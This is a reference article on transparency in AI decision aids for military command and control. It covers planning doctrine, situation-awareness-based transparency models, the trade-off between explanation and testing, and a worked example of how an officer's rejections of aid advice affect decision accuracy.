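# Transparency of AI Decision Aids in Military Command and Control

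## Command and control, AI decision aids and the meaning of transparency

Command and control (C2) means the people, processes and systems by which a commander plans, directs and monitors military operations. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in C2 as decision aids, which provide information or recommendations while a human keeps the authority to decide. Some aids combine sensor reports into a single map or mark probable targets in aerial images, and newer ones draft plans. The commander is responsible for the result in every case. Many researchers and some military authorities have therefore argued that these aids must be transparent, meaning that users should be able to see what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Experiments testing this claim have produced mixed results, which depend largely on what "transparent" means and how much time the user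 has.

### The headquarters and its planning cycle

A headquarters consists of a commander and a staff, and directs subordinate units that have their own commanders. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) places the commander at the core of C2, as the person who makes decisions and directs action. The staff are the officers and specialists who handle areas such as intelligence, operations and supply. Much of their work is filtering information for the commander, who usually cannot sort through all the incoming data during a crisis. The staff analyze it and pass on what the commander needs for the next decision. Commanders thus depended on other people's selections and summaries long before anyone proposed automating this work.

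Subordinate units carry out the plan and adapt it when circumstances change. They follow the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at its end. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, advises that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, since soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Commanders can delegate authority in this way, but they remain solely responsible for what their subordinates do with it. Subordinates, in turn, answer to their commander for how they use it. A decision aid by definition holds no authority, so using one does not change this arrangement.

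Command and control runs in a cycle of planning, preparing, executing and assessing. In planning, the commander and staff study the situation and work out how to reach the desired end. Preparing covers rehearsals, inspections, coordination with neighboring forces and late changes to the plan. During execution, the commander lets subordinates make more of the decisions on the spot. Assessing means comparing events with the plan and checking whether the facts and assumptions behind it still hold. The U.S. Air Force stresses that the four activities overlap and repeat. A staff may have time to spare as it plans next week's operation while officers in the same building have minutes to redirect aircraft already in flight, and an explanation that suits the planners may be useless to those officers.

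Most of what AI developers hope to speed up lies in planning. The staff compare several candidate plans for accomplishing a mission, called courses of action (COAs), before the commander chooses one. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes the U.S. Army's procedure as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply critical and creative thinking, together with doctrine, to a problem. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook for junior leaders, *Military Decisionmaking Process*, lists the procedure's seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, COA development, COA analysis, COA comparison, COA approval by the commander, and production of orders.

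The staff of a brigade that has to cross a river might develop one course of action that uses a bridge and another that uses a ford upstream. The planning summary in the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* requires that the courses of action differ from each other and that each address all the assigned tasks. The staff then war-game each one against the enemy's likely responses, which exposes weak points and suggests contingency plans. The Sri Lanka Navy follows much the same process. Its planners evaluate the surviving options against set criteria and against each other, and the commander decides.

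For the comparison, staffs often use a decision matrix, a table that scores each option on each criterion. Suppose the bridge scores 3 for speed and 1 for protection from enemy fire, and the ford scores 1 and 3, with higher numbers better. If the staff count speed double, the bridge wins by 7 to 5. If they count protection double, the ford wins by the same margin. A commander who sees only the winner cannot tell that the result depended on a weight somebody chose. The commander can ask a human staff about the weights, but software must be designed to show them.

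### Where AI enters

Fusion, the oldest of the three uses, combines data from many sources. Air defense centers already merge radar and intelligence reports into one picture of the sky. The U.S. Air Force says AI "offers the promise" of collating and analyzing such data at the speed combat demands, which is an expectation rather than a reported result. Target proposal builds on fusion. Once a system has combined the data, software can search them for objects that match a description and show those objects to an operator. The Maven Smart System, a U.S. military platform for data fusion and targeting, is a prominent fielded example.

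Using decision aids to draft plans is newer. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by U.S. Army researchers, proposes a suite of tools that would create, analyze and compare courses of action at the same time instead of in sequence. Staff officers would correct a draft by talking to the system, sketching on a board or moving units in a virtual sandbox. The system would return the revised plan with estimates of its chance of success and of the uncertainty in those estimates, and the commander would make the final choice. The paper illustrates this vision with invented accounts by soldiers of the future and gives no evidence that the tools would work. It also suggests that the repetition, group discussion and restating of ideas in present-day staff work developed so that people under stress would understand the situation and trust one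 another. Software that removes those steps to save time may also remove that understanding.

Decision aids differ greatly in how far anyone can inspect their workings. A rule-based aid applies conditions that people wrote, such as "if the bridge cannot bear the weight of a tank, exclude the bridge." The classic example is MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. When asked about its advice, it could print the chain of rules it had applied. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of research needs by an expert committee, credits such traces with improving both trust and insight. It also notes that a complete trace may be far more than the listener wants and may follow a line of reasoning the listener does not share. Even so, the trace shows the steps the program took.

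A learned classifier's results are harder to explain. Engineers train it on labeled examples, such as thousands of images of trucks and tanks, until it sorts new images correctly. It stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights. An engineer can print every weight, but no single weight corresponds to a reason such as "it has tracks." Some learned models are simple enough for a person to follow. Deep learning, however, uses networks with many layers of such weights. The National Academies committee doubts that a full causal explanation of these networks will always be possible, and it compares the task to explaining how one rides a bicycle. Analysts can often show which features of an image weighed most in a result, which helps but leaves out most of the computation.

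Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are also deep-learning systems, and their weights are just as hard to read. But a user can ask one why it recommends the ford and get a fluent explanation. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text. The explanation may be accurate, but unlike MYCIN's trace, it is not guaranteed to give the reasons that produced the recommendation. Researchers can partly examine what happens inside these models, but no method yet gives a staff officer a complete and readable record.

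Real systems may combine all three types. A classifier might identify the vehicles near the bridge, a set of rules might score the crossing sites, and a language model might write the summary for the commander. The rules could be inspected, but they would still rely on an identification that nobody can fully explain. Learned components also change when their makers retrain or update them, sometimes remotely and, as the committee notes, with little notice to the operator. What users learned about the system in training may then no longer be true.

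### Situation awareness and the common operating picture

Researchers who study operators of complex machines judge a display largely by its effect on situation awareness (SA). SA has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding their meaning, and projecting what comes next. At the river, an intelligence officer perceives three vehicles beside the bridge (level 1), understands that they belong to engineers laying explosives (level 2), and expects the bridge to be down by nightfall (level 3). The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, the best-known scheme for what an AI agent should tell its operator, is based on these levels.

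Uncertainty can enter at each of them. Drawing on work by Mica Endsley and Debra Jones, the National Academies committee separates doubt about the data, which may be missing, old, contradictory or from a poor source, from doubt about how an algorithm has classified them. Projections of future events are also uncertain, as is the choice of a COA, which may fail even if the forecast is sound. If the photograph of the vehicles is six hours old, the remedy is another reconnaissance flight, but if it is fresh and the classifier cannot tell engineers from a supply party, an experienced analyst should look at it. A commander who sees only "70 percent confidence" cannot tell which of the two to order.

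Several headquarters can track an operation on a common operating picture, a display of the data they share. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the U.S. Air Force merged satellite communications, airborne command platforms and surveillance feeds into such a picture at its air operations center. The U.S. Army builds its version from what it calls relevant information, meaning whatever is important to the commander and staff in exercising command and control. The Army also tells commanders to limit how much information they ask for, because a staff that must look for every detail is less likely to find the important ones.

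Shared situation awareness is a common understanding of the situation, to the extent that team members' tasks require it. A common picture does not guarantee this understanding. Two headquarters can look at the same symbol beside a bridge, and one may take it for a threat while the other assumes that somebody has already dealt with it. Automated fusion makes a common understanding harder to reach, because a symbol that looks like an observation may be a classifier's best guess.

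### Two senses of transparency, and two kinds of access

Engineers have used the word "transparent" in two nearly opposite ways. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls them "seeing-through" and "seeing-into." A machine is transparent in the older, seeing-through sense if the user does not notice it. With fast links and good feedback, for example, the operator of a remote-controlled robot feels present at the distant site. Seeing-into transparency requires the machine to be conspicuous, so that the user can follow what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A fused map that hides its sources behind clean symbols has good seeing-through transparency but poor seeing-into transparency. Debates about military decision aids concern seeing-into transparency, which is what "transparency" means from here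 on.

The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency from explainability. Display transparency is real-time information on what the AI is doing and will do next. For example, when an aid is comparing two river crossings, the screen might show that it is re-scoring both after a new drone image and will switch its recommendation if a second image confirms the presence of explosives. Explainability is backward-looking information on the logic or factors behind an output, for instance that the ford scored higher because protection counted double.

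The distinction matters because operators sometimes have little time. People under heavy workload generally cannot absorb long explanations, so the committee expects operators in fast-moving situations to rely on the display while they decide. Explanations would mostly help them understand the system better for the next occasion. When there is time to read, as when a staff weighs a recommended COA before approval, both the display and explanations can directly inform the decision. The committee presents this as its opinion and acknowledges a rival view that operators in combat will be too busy even for the display, so they must get to know the system beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in reviews.

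Both positions presuppose a difference between displaying information and having someone understand it. This reference uses two terms of its own for the difference, which are not standard in the field. An operator has informational access when the data, assumptions and reasons behind an AI output are available, and cognitive access when the operator can understand and use them in the time available. If the river-crossing aid keeps a complete log of every input, weight and score, but the commander has two minutes to decide, the commander has full informational access and almost no cognitive access, because nobody can read the log in that time. A line stating that the ranking reverses if speed counts double would disclose far less but might be more useful.

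This information should produce calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The familiar failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequate checking, but people can also ignore an aid that would have helped them. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively when needed. If an aid is right 90 times in 100, an officer who accepts everything it recommends will also be right 90 times. That looks like a good record, but the officer will have caught none of the ten errors. A transparent display that only made the officer more willing to accept advice would not prevent those errors.

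## The argument that human partners need access to the AI's reasoning

An aid's record of 90 right recommendations in 100 does not show which ten were wrong, and the case for transparency begins there. Set out in order, it runs as follows:

- The commander stays responsible for the decision and must therefore be able to refuse the aid's advice.
- Refusing well means telling good advice from bad in the case at hand.
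- An average success rate does not identify the bad case, least of all in conditions the aid's makers did not plan for.
- The operator therefore needs reasons specific to the case.

The claim about responsibility is a rule of law and doctrine that no experiment could refute, but it does not by itself give anyone the power to refuse. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish discuss what diplomats call nominal human control. An organization includes a person mainly to satisfy policy or to absorb blame, but that person has too little time, understanding or ability to change what the system does. A commander in this position is formally responsible but could not have decided otherwise. For the responsibility to be meaningful, the commander must be able to refuse in practice.

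Refusing advice well requires, almost by definition, telling good advice from bad. However, commanders can also refuse by category, for instance by forbidding the use of an aid at night. Such a rule requires knowing the aid's general weaknesses, but not insight into any particular recommendation.

An average accuracy figure can hide conditions in which a system always fails. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* gives the example of an operator who hears that her machine teammate is 90 percent accurate. The system may fail every time in poor visibility and never otherwise, so the figure would mislead her in fog. For untested conditions, there is no accuracy figure. How far accuracy drops in unfamiliar conditions varies by system and has to be measured. The National Academies committee counts brittleness among the known weaknesses of AI in complex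 settings such as military operations.

The argument's weakest step is the one to its conclusion. The fog example shows that the operator needs information about the case, but not necessarily the AI's reasoning. A look out of the window and a test report broken down by visibility would be enough. The AI's reasoning becomes valuable when the fault lies in something no test report lists. Suppose the river-crossing aid recommends the bridge because its database gives a load limit of 60 tonnes, and an engineer on the staff knows that a flood weakened the bridge last week. If the screen shows this limit, the engineer can spot the error.

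This works only if the display includes the figure that matters, someone present knows it is wrong, and that person has time to look at it. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question, as is the larger question of whether operators who see reasons reject more bad advice without also rejecting too much good advice. In 2022 the National Academies committee still listed better ways of telling people when to rely on an AI system as something researchers needed to develop.

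### A worked example

Suppose an aid recommends one of two crossings in each of 100 cases. Exactly one crossing is right each time, and the aid picks it in 90 cases. An officer who rejects the recommendation takes the other crossing, which is right only when the aid is wrong. All mistakes are equally serious.

If 90 of an aid's 100 recommendations are right, an officer who knows nothing about the individual cases does best by accepting them all. Rejecting ten at random would, on average, catch one error and discard nine good recommendations, leaving 82 right decisions. If the aid gives its reasons, and these let the officer catch 6 of the 10 errors while wrongly rejecting 3 of the 90 good recommendations, the officer makes 90 + 6 − 3 = 93 right decisions. A more suspicious officer given the same reasons could reject enough good recommendations to end up with 90 or fewer right decisions.

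| What the officer does | Errors caught (of 10) | Good recommendations rejected (of 90) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Rejects ten at random | 1 | 9 | 82 |
| Reads the reasons and judges well | 6 | 3 | 93 |
| Reads the reasons and is too suspicious | 6 | 6 | 90 |
| Reads the reasons and finds fault everywhere | 6 | 9 | 87 |

More generally, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *h* the share of wrong recommendations the officer rejects, and *f* the share of right recommendations the officer rejects. The share of right decisions is then

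*p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *pf*.

This beats accepting everything only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). For an aid that is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold is 9, so the officer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. The officer who scored 93 rejected 60 percent of the bad ones and 3.3 percent of the good ones, a ratio of 18.

The threshold rises steeply as aids improve. If the same officer, with the same rates of rejection, worked with an aid that was right only 60 percent of the time, the score would rise from 60 to 82. With an aid that was right 99 percent of the time, it would fall from 99 to about 96, because there would be almost no errors to catch and plenty of good advice to reject. This officer's rejections would lower the score once the aid's reliability exceeded about 95 percent. Reasons that help people supervise a mediocre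 aid may therefore do harm with an excellent one, unless people also become better at using them.

Persuasive reasons can also lower the score. An officer who sees no reasons but knows the area might catch 4 errors and wrongly reject 1 good recommendation, also scoring 93. If fluent explanations then lead the officer to drop every objection, the score falls back to 90. A later section covers experiments that tested which of these patterns people follow.

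In practice, mistakes seldom do equal harm, although the example assumes they do. If accepting a wrong recommendation did five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the officer who found fault everywhere would do less harm than one who accepted everything. The first officer's 4 remaining errors and 9 wrong rejections would add up to 29 units of harm, against 50 for the second. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, assumes that responsible designers would have a similar preference and would set targeting systems to miss some real targets in order to strike fewer wrong ones.

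Planners also tend to have more than two options. With three courses of action, catching an error still leaves two to choose from. If the officer who caught 6 errors and lost 3 good recommendations had to guess between the remaining two, he or she could expect only 3 of the 6 catches to lead to the right plan, which would bring the score back to 90. Knowing why a recommendation is bad is then worth much more than knowing only that it is bad, since the reason may point to a better plan.

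### The Army Research Laboratory's case

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory apply the argument to headquarters. They start from meaningful human control, a principle from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The principle's first premise is that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness of what is happening, is not exercising control.

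The button-pressing premise is the one that bears on decision aids, and Madison and colleagues extend it from weapons to planning tools. They warn that commanders could end up merely supervising AI outputs, without enough understanding to step in, and that this could raise doubts about who is accountable. Boardman and McNeish describe work for NATO that breaks human control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree:

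- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
- ability to change what the system does
- time to decide and step in
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict how the system will behave

Understanding the system includes knowing where its information came from, how good that information is, and why the system recommends what it does. NATO's researchers thus distinguish understanding a recommendation from predicting the system's behavior. This distinction matters because critics argue that prediction is enough.

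Madison and colleagues then focus on two routine meetings that commanders use to control human subordinates. In a confirmation brief, subordinate commanders restate the mission and the commander's intent and outline their own tasks. According to the Marine Corps University, this lets the senior commander find gaps in the plan and see where subordinates' plans differ from it. In a back brief, subordinates explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, timings, risks and the extra resources they need. Madison and colleagues argue that commanders come to trust people who can show they have thought their plans through.

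These briefings suggest what transparency might look like in a planning aid. Before drafting a plan, the aid could restate its task, for example "find the fastest crossing for a brigade, ignoring exposure to fire." A commander who cared about exposure would see at once that the goal was wrong. After drafting the plan, the aid could list the assumptions it depends on. Holder, Huang and colleagues similarly argue in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* that people and AI agents work better together the better each can understand the other's capabilities, limits, inputs and outputs.

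Madison and colleagues cite the 2003 Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq to show the harm poor communication can do. Units there relied on radio without face-to-face briefings, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. The example is plausible, but it involved no AI, and a single battle cannot show that briefings would have prevented the attack. The paper does not compare units that held briefings with units that did not.

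The rest of their case concerns trust. A commander who doubts a staff officer's estimate can ask to see the analysis. If an AI system is a black box, its users cannot see how it reaches its outputs and may trust it too much or too little. Madison and colleagues consider trust in AI more fragile than trust between people because it depends more on whether the system is transparent and reliable. They concede that transparency achieves little if the display is hard to read, and expect training to make up for some design faults.

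They also expect AI to reduce the number of people a headquarters needs, and they suggest that software might prepare orders and plans with little human oversight while people keep the critical decisions. But the staff officers AI would replace are the people a commander now questions. If no staff officer drafted the plan, none can explain it, and the commander has to depend on the software's account.

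### The automation conundrum

Giving someone the power to refuse does not keep that person ready to use it. Mica Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) sets out this problem, the automation conundrum mentioned earlier, in which supervisors become less alert as a system becomes more reliable. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), an article on her work, explains that people grow complacent when nothing goes wrong, trust the automation too much, and get bored. All three problems increase as the automation improves.

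The conundrum worsens the problem in the worked example. With a more reliable aid, the officer already needs better judgment to pick out a few bad recommendations from many good ones. If the conundrum holds, the officer's judgment also gets worse as the aid becomes more reliable. If the aid is right 98 times in 100, an officer who has read 60 sound explanations in a row has little reason to read the next one closely, though it may be the one with the outdated load limit.

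Supporters of transparency reasonably argue that a good display would keep the officer aware of the situation between the aid's errors. But the officer has to look at it, and officers will stop reading a display that requires close attention every time. One remedy is to show little in routine cases and highlight what is unusual, such as an old photograph or a close score between two plans. This works only if the aid can detect unusual cases. An aid that did not recognize fog, for example, could not warn the officer about it.

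Endsley is concerned with operators who monitor automation and may have to take manual control, as in aviation or driving. A staff officer who edits and compares draft plans is more active than someone watching an autopilot, and may stay more alert. The conundrum is an empirical generalization, and how strongly it holds in planning work has to be measured. It applies most clearly to aids that send a steady stream of similar recommendations, such as probable targets, for quick approval.

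### Commanders cannot see inside their staff's heads either

Military organizations have always relied on minds that nobody can inspect. Wood points out that humans are opaque, even to themselves, and often cannot say how they know what a familiar person or animal will do. His main comparison is with combat assault dogs. A handler cannot find out exactly why a dog acts as it does, but after the two have trained together for a long time, the handler can predict its behavior and recognize when it may misbehave. An animal psychologist might know more about what drives dogs in general but predict that dog's behavior less well.

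Wood also gives the example of his own dog, Buddy. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, each of which calls for a different response. He could write down what each kind looks like, but a stranger who read that the sniffing becomes "faster and more frantic" near food would not know what to compare it with. On this view, familiarity gives people an understanding that explanations cannot replace. Wood therefore wants armed forces to assign dedicated handlers to opaque AI systems and, ideally, to train handlers and systems together.

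A commander can, however, test a staff officer's reasoning without reading the officer's mind. The commander can ask where an estimate came from, what would change it and whether the officer considered a particular river crossing. The answers may not describe what went on in the officer's head, but they can still expose a false assumption because the commander can check them against the map and what other people know. Dogs cannot answer such questions, but they are not used to recommend plans for a brigade. The comparison with human partners therefore defeats the demand for a complete view of an AI system's workings, but not the demand for answers that people can check.

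Familiarity also helps only if the other party is fairly stable and makes mistakes people can learn to expect. Here the Army researchers, McDowell and colleagues, disagree with Wood about the facts. They assume that the most capable future systems will resemble "alien" intelligence more than animal intelligence, which would make them hard for people to understand. If so, a handler's instincts might fail when the system did something new. McDowell and colleagues do not test this assumption. Wood acknowledges many differences between animals and AI, and he offers no measurements of how well handlers predict AI systems.

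Military practice also supports the objection. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail. They prefer to build on mission command, in which leaders state their intent, desired outcome and acceptable risk, then trust subordinates to choose the means. A commander who works this way does not approve every choice and does not need the reasons behind each one.

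In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, though, mission command requires trust based on competence at the assigned task, and commanders must make sure that everyone understands the problem. Hepworth and colleagues find that machines can satisfy several of the principles of mission command only in some contexts. A commander who delegates checks the understanding behind a subordinate's decisions, as in a confirmation brief, rather than each decision. Delegation also suits decision aids less well than it suits robots that act on their own, because an aid has no authority to act and its user must still choose.

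### Testing and training instead of explanation

People board aircraft and take medicines without knowing how they work, because somebody has tested them. Wood argues similarly that if soldiers can reliably predict how a weapon will behave where they plan to use it, that may be enough for them to use it responsibly. They need to know when it works and when it does not, which training can teach them, but they do not need an engineer's understanding of it. Test results also have the advantage of describing what a system did, whereas an explanation may be misleading (see the later section on AI explanations).

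The objection is strong where conditions are stable and testers can reproduce them. An operator who knows that a classifier fails in fog can switch it off in fog. Requiring explanations may also reduce accuracy. Brookings describes a trade-off in which more complex models tend to be more accurate and harder to explain. If an opaque aid were right 90 times in 100 and an explainable one 86 times, users of the explainable aid would have to correct four more errors than they introduced per 100 cases to match the opaque one. Engineers would need to measure whether the trade-off exists for a given task and how large it is.

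Testing is less conclusive for AI used in war than for aircraft or medicines. Brookings notes that testers cannot try every combination of circumstances, so some failures will remain unknown. They also cannot infer how a team will perform from separate tests of the person and the machine. A system that learns in use may change so much that earlier results no longer apply, and repeated testing is slow and expensive. McDowell and colleagues expect both sides in a future war to deploy new technology quickly and let it learn in the field. This pace, which they consider incompatible with traditional military training, would leave handlers little time to become familiar with a system.

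Test scores can also hide faulty reasoning. Brookings describes a hypothetical computer vision system that confuses two buildings and marks the wrong one for an airstrike, but enemy fighters happen to be in that building too. Judged by its outcome, the strike would count as a success, and the fault would remain for the next mission. Evidence about why the system chose the building could reveal the mistake. Engineers could use that evidence when reviewing the strike afterwards, and Wood himself sees the greatest value of explanations in such reviews. An operator who saw before the strike that the system had matched the wrong entrance could call off the attack.

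An organization can therefore use tests to decide whether to adopt an aid and under what limits. Case-specific reasons can help with the cases that fall within those limits but that the aid still gets wrong. The better the tests identify where an aid fails, the fewer of these cases remain.

### Simple systems and short deadlines

Wood also doubted that most military systems of his day needed explainable AI, research that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI at all. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radio signals typical of radar stations, and missile defense guns identify threats mainly by speed and heading. Where such systems did include AI, he judged much of it simple enough to be transparent already. Some systems were opaque, such as the AI pilots that beat humans in simulated dogfights, but he thought mistakes about targets were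 unlikely in that setting. When weapons operate with no human supervision, no one would be there to read an explanation during the mission.

These observations are about weapons and carry over only partly to command and control. Decision aids have a human reader by definition. A language model that drafts courses of action is also complex, and any of the many assumptions in its plan could be wrong. Wood limits his claim accordingly and accepts that opaque systems will spread.

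His objections to explanations for those opaque systems are more troubling. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused the error, while a full one may take too long to read in combat and require the training of a computer scientist. Commanders might also assume that anyone can operate a system that explains itself, or move operators between systems without proper training. Explainability could then become a "check box" that allows a system into service even though nobody knows it well enough to use it safely.

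The check-box danger is real, but it comes from how organizations approve equipment, and they could misuse a certificate of testing in the same way. The shortage of time is harder to answer, and it limits where the argument for transparency applies. A planning staff with a day to examine a draft can, much like Wood's engineers, study a system's reasons and correct faults before anyone acts on them, but an officer with thirty seconds to approve a target doesn't have time to do so.

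Boardman and McNeish accept that people sometimes cannot supervise a system in real time, because an enemy is jamming communications, the system must respond too quickly, or there are more systems than people can watch. Commanders then have to exercise control beforehand, by limiting where, when and for how long a system may operate and setting the conditions under which it must stop. To set those limits well, they need to know before the operation starts how the system tends to fail.

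## What operators need to be told, in research models and official rules

Researchers have written specific but non-binding lists of what an AI system should tell the commanders and staff officers who rely on it. Governments have also written principles and rules on the subject, some of them binding, but these mostly do not specify what should appear on the screen.

### The SAT model

The SAT model comes from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In this literature, an agent is a robot or program that pursues goals with some independence. Most of the laboratory's examples are unmanned vehicles, but one of its projects was a decision aid, a planner that suggests missions for several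 vehicles and leaves the operator to accept or reject the plan.

The model has three levels. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a set of briefing slides, attaches a question to each:

- Level 1: What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? The display shows the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2: Why is the agent doing it? The display shows the agent's reasoning and the constraints it took into account, such as terrain, fuel, risk and the trade-offs between alternatives.
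- Level 3: What should the operator expect to happen? The display shows the predicted consequences, the chances of success and failure, and how uncertain those predictions are.

Each SAT level corresponds to a level of situation awareness. Situation awareness is the state of a person's knowledge, and its levels build on each other, since a person must notice three vehicles beside a bridge before working out what they are doing. The SAT levels describe what an interface supplies, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an urgent situation the operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. An officer redirecting a column under fire might see "use the bridge, across in three hours" without the reasons. This saves reading time, but it also leaves out the load limit that an engineer could have recognized as wrong. Omitting level 2 is therefore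 safest when somebody has already checked the assumptions.

The 2014 report does not claim that transparency will increase trust, since operators should trust an agent less once they can see that it is unreliable. It sorts an operator's decisions into five outcomes: accepting good advice, rejecting good advice, accepting bad advice, rejecting bad advice and choosing something better, and rejecting bad advice but making another mistake. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations does not separate the last two outcomes.

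More information also gives operators more to read. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise with the amount on the screen, although an agent can offset some of this by doing calculations the operator would otherwise do, such as estimating the chance of success. They left measuring these effects to experiments, which the next section covers. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defense science agency, found that the early experiments had not settled how much information operators should get, or what type.

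### Showing uncertainty

The SAT model places uncertainty at level 3, as a property of predictions. This is too narrow, because an agent can also be wrong about the present. When the laboratory's own designers built a display for a supply-carrying robot, they drew halos around the icons of objects the robot had detected to show uncertainty about what was there, which is level 1 information.

People are also bad at reading probabilities. An increase in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but the same change looks large when expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Expected failures drop from five in a hundred to one. After reviewing studies of such errors, Chen and colleagues recommend ranges instead of single figures, graphics for comparing options, and special training for very high and very low probabilities. They admit that the literature is far from clear about the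 best format.

One of their recommendations is open to question because it lets whoever chooses the wording influence the commander's choice. They advise military designers to express outcomes as the chance of success, not the chance of failure, because people who think in terms of losses tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss. But a commander responsible for the losses has good reason to see both figures, such as a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of failure.

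The report describes a simpler format for showing the quality of the underlying data. Rovira and colleagues marked each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which falls as the information ages. When the task was demanding, people who had these colors lost less performance than people who used the aid without them. De Visser and colleagues combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust in a single icon. Chen and colleagues object that the icon has too many possible combinations to remember, and that two of them may look almost identical. The icon gives an officer informational access to all five kinds of evidence, but no cognitive access to any of them if the officer cannot decode it in time.

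### Informing the machine

Communication in the original model runs from the agent to the operator. Chen, Lakhmani, Stowers and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, added communication in the other direction. They argue that an agent cannot make the best plan unless it has the human's intent, constraints and overall objective. In their example, an agent builds a plan around three constraints. The operator has read an intelligence report that the agent lacks, realizes that one constraint no longer matters, and tells the agent to ignore it. Without a display of the agent's reasoning, the operator would not have known that this constraint was affecting the plan.

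Their revised version, the Dynamic SAT model, treats the three levels as parts of a loop. Choosing a plan limits the possible outcomes, and changing the reasoning changes the projections. If events do not match the projections, the agent plans again. The human can step in at any point to change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a projection.

At the river, an engineer who knew about the flood could lower the bridge's recorded load limit from 60 tonnes to 40. The aid would then have to reroute the heavier tanks to the ford, keep the lighter vehicles on the bridge, and recalculate the crossing time. It would also have to flag the changes to the plan, since the commander may already have approved the earlier version. The staff would need to see the data's provenance (where it came from, how old it is and who changed it), because the aid would carry a mistaken correction through the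 plan too.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest a chat box for such corrections, which would require either extensive user training or software that understands ordinary language well. Language models have made the second option much more realistic since 2018. However, a model that replies "understood, 40 tonnes" may not have applied the new limit everywhere in the plan, so the display should also show the changed figure and everything that depends on it. In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues hypothesize that two-way communication could preserve the benefits of transparency without overloading people. Typing corrections also takes time that a busy staff may not have.

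### Three other schemes

A year before the SAT model appeared, Lyons's *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013) sorted what a robot should convey about itself into four "models." The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and general rules of behavior, including whether it may ever override a human. The task model covers its current goal, progress, abilities and errors. The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions, and the environment model covers its understanding of terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

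Much of this overlaps with SAT, but SAT is mainly a guide to what goes on the screen, while Lyons puts more weight on general knowledge of the system. For example, users who know that a robot combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors can discount its conclusions if they learn that somebody has tampered with the ground sensors, even though the robot has detected nothing wrong. Users can gain this knowledge in training, so it need not take up screen space during an operation.

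Lyons also wants the robot to show users what information it has about them. It should indicate which tasks belong to the human and which to the machine, and detect when a person is tired, afraid or overloaded. Detecting these states suits decision aids poorly. Lyons suggests that a robot could take on more autonomy while an overloaded human recovers, but a decision aid has no authority to act. An exhausted commander should hand over to a deputy instead. Showing the division of tasks is more useful in a headquarters, where a display could name the officer responsible for checking each assumption.

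*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from interdependence, meaning what people and machines need from each other in joint work. It sets three requirements. Each party must be able to see the relevant state of the other (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence the other's behavior (directability). Observability roughly matches SAT's level 1, and predictability its level 3. The scheme has no separate requirement for reasons, so they matter only as far as they help people observe, predict or direct the machine. This is close to Wood's view that soldiers may need to predict a system more than they need to understand it.

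The 2014 version of SAT covers the information operators need, so it has no counterpart to directability, which is the power to direct the aid. A planner might see that an aid counts speed double when comparing crossings but be unable to change that weighting. The aid would be transparent, but the planner could only accept or reject its result. A directable aid would let the planner double the weight of protection instead and see the new ranking before the staff meeting ends.

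The most recent scheme, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), sorts 361 written requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories and 21 subcategories. It separates information that keeps people aware of a system's status from information meant to shape a decision. The largest category, communication and decision support, has 100 requirements, 23 of which concern the reasons for recommendations and the consequences of following them.

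Only three of the 361 requirements would make a decision aid report its limits. One of them, from a NASA standard, requires aids to notify the operator when a problem is beyond their capability. Mavridou and colleagues assembled a second collection of 448 requirements from 19 other sources, including some on defense, and found none of this kind. They regard this as a gap in how engineers specify systems. They may have found so few partly because their search focused on robots and deliberately left out the term "human-machine teaming," which is used for software assistants, among other things. A search for planning software might have found more.

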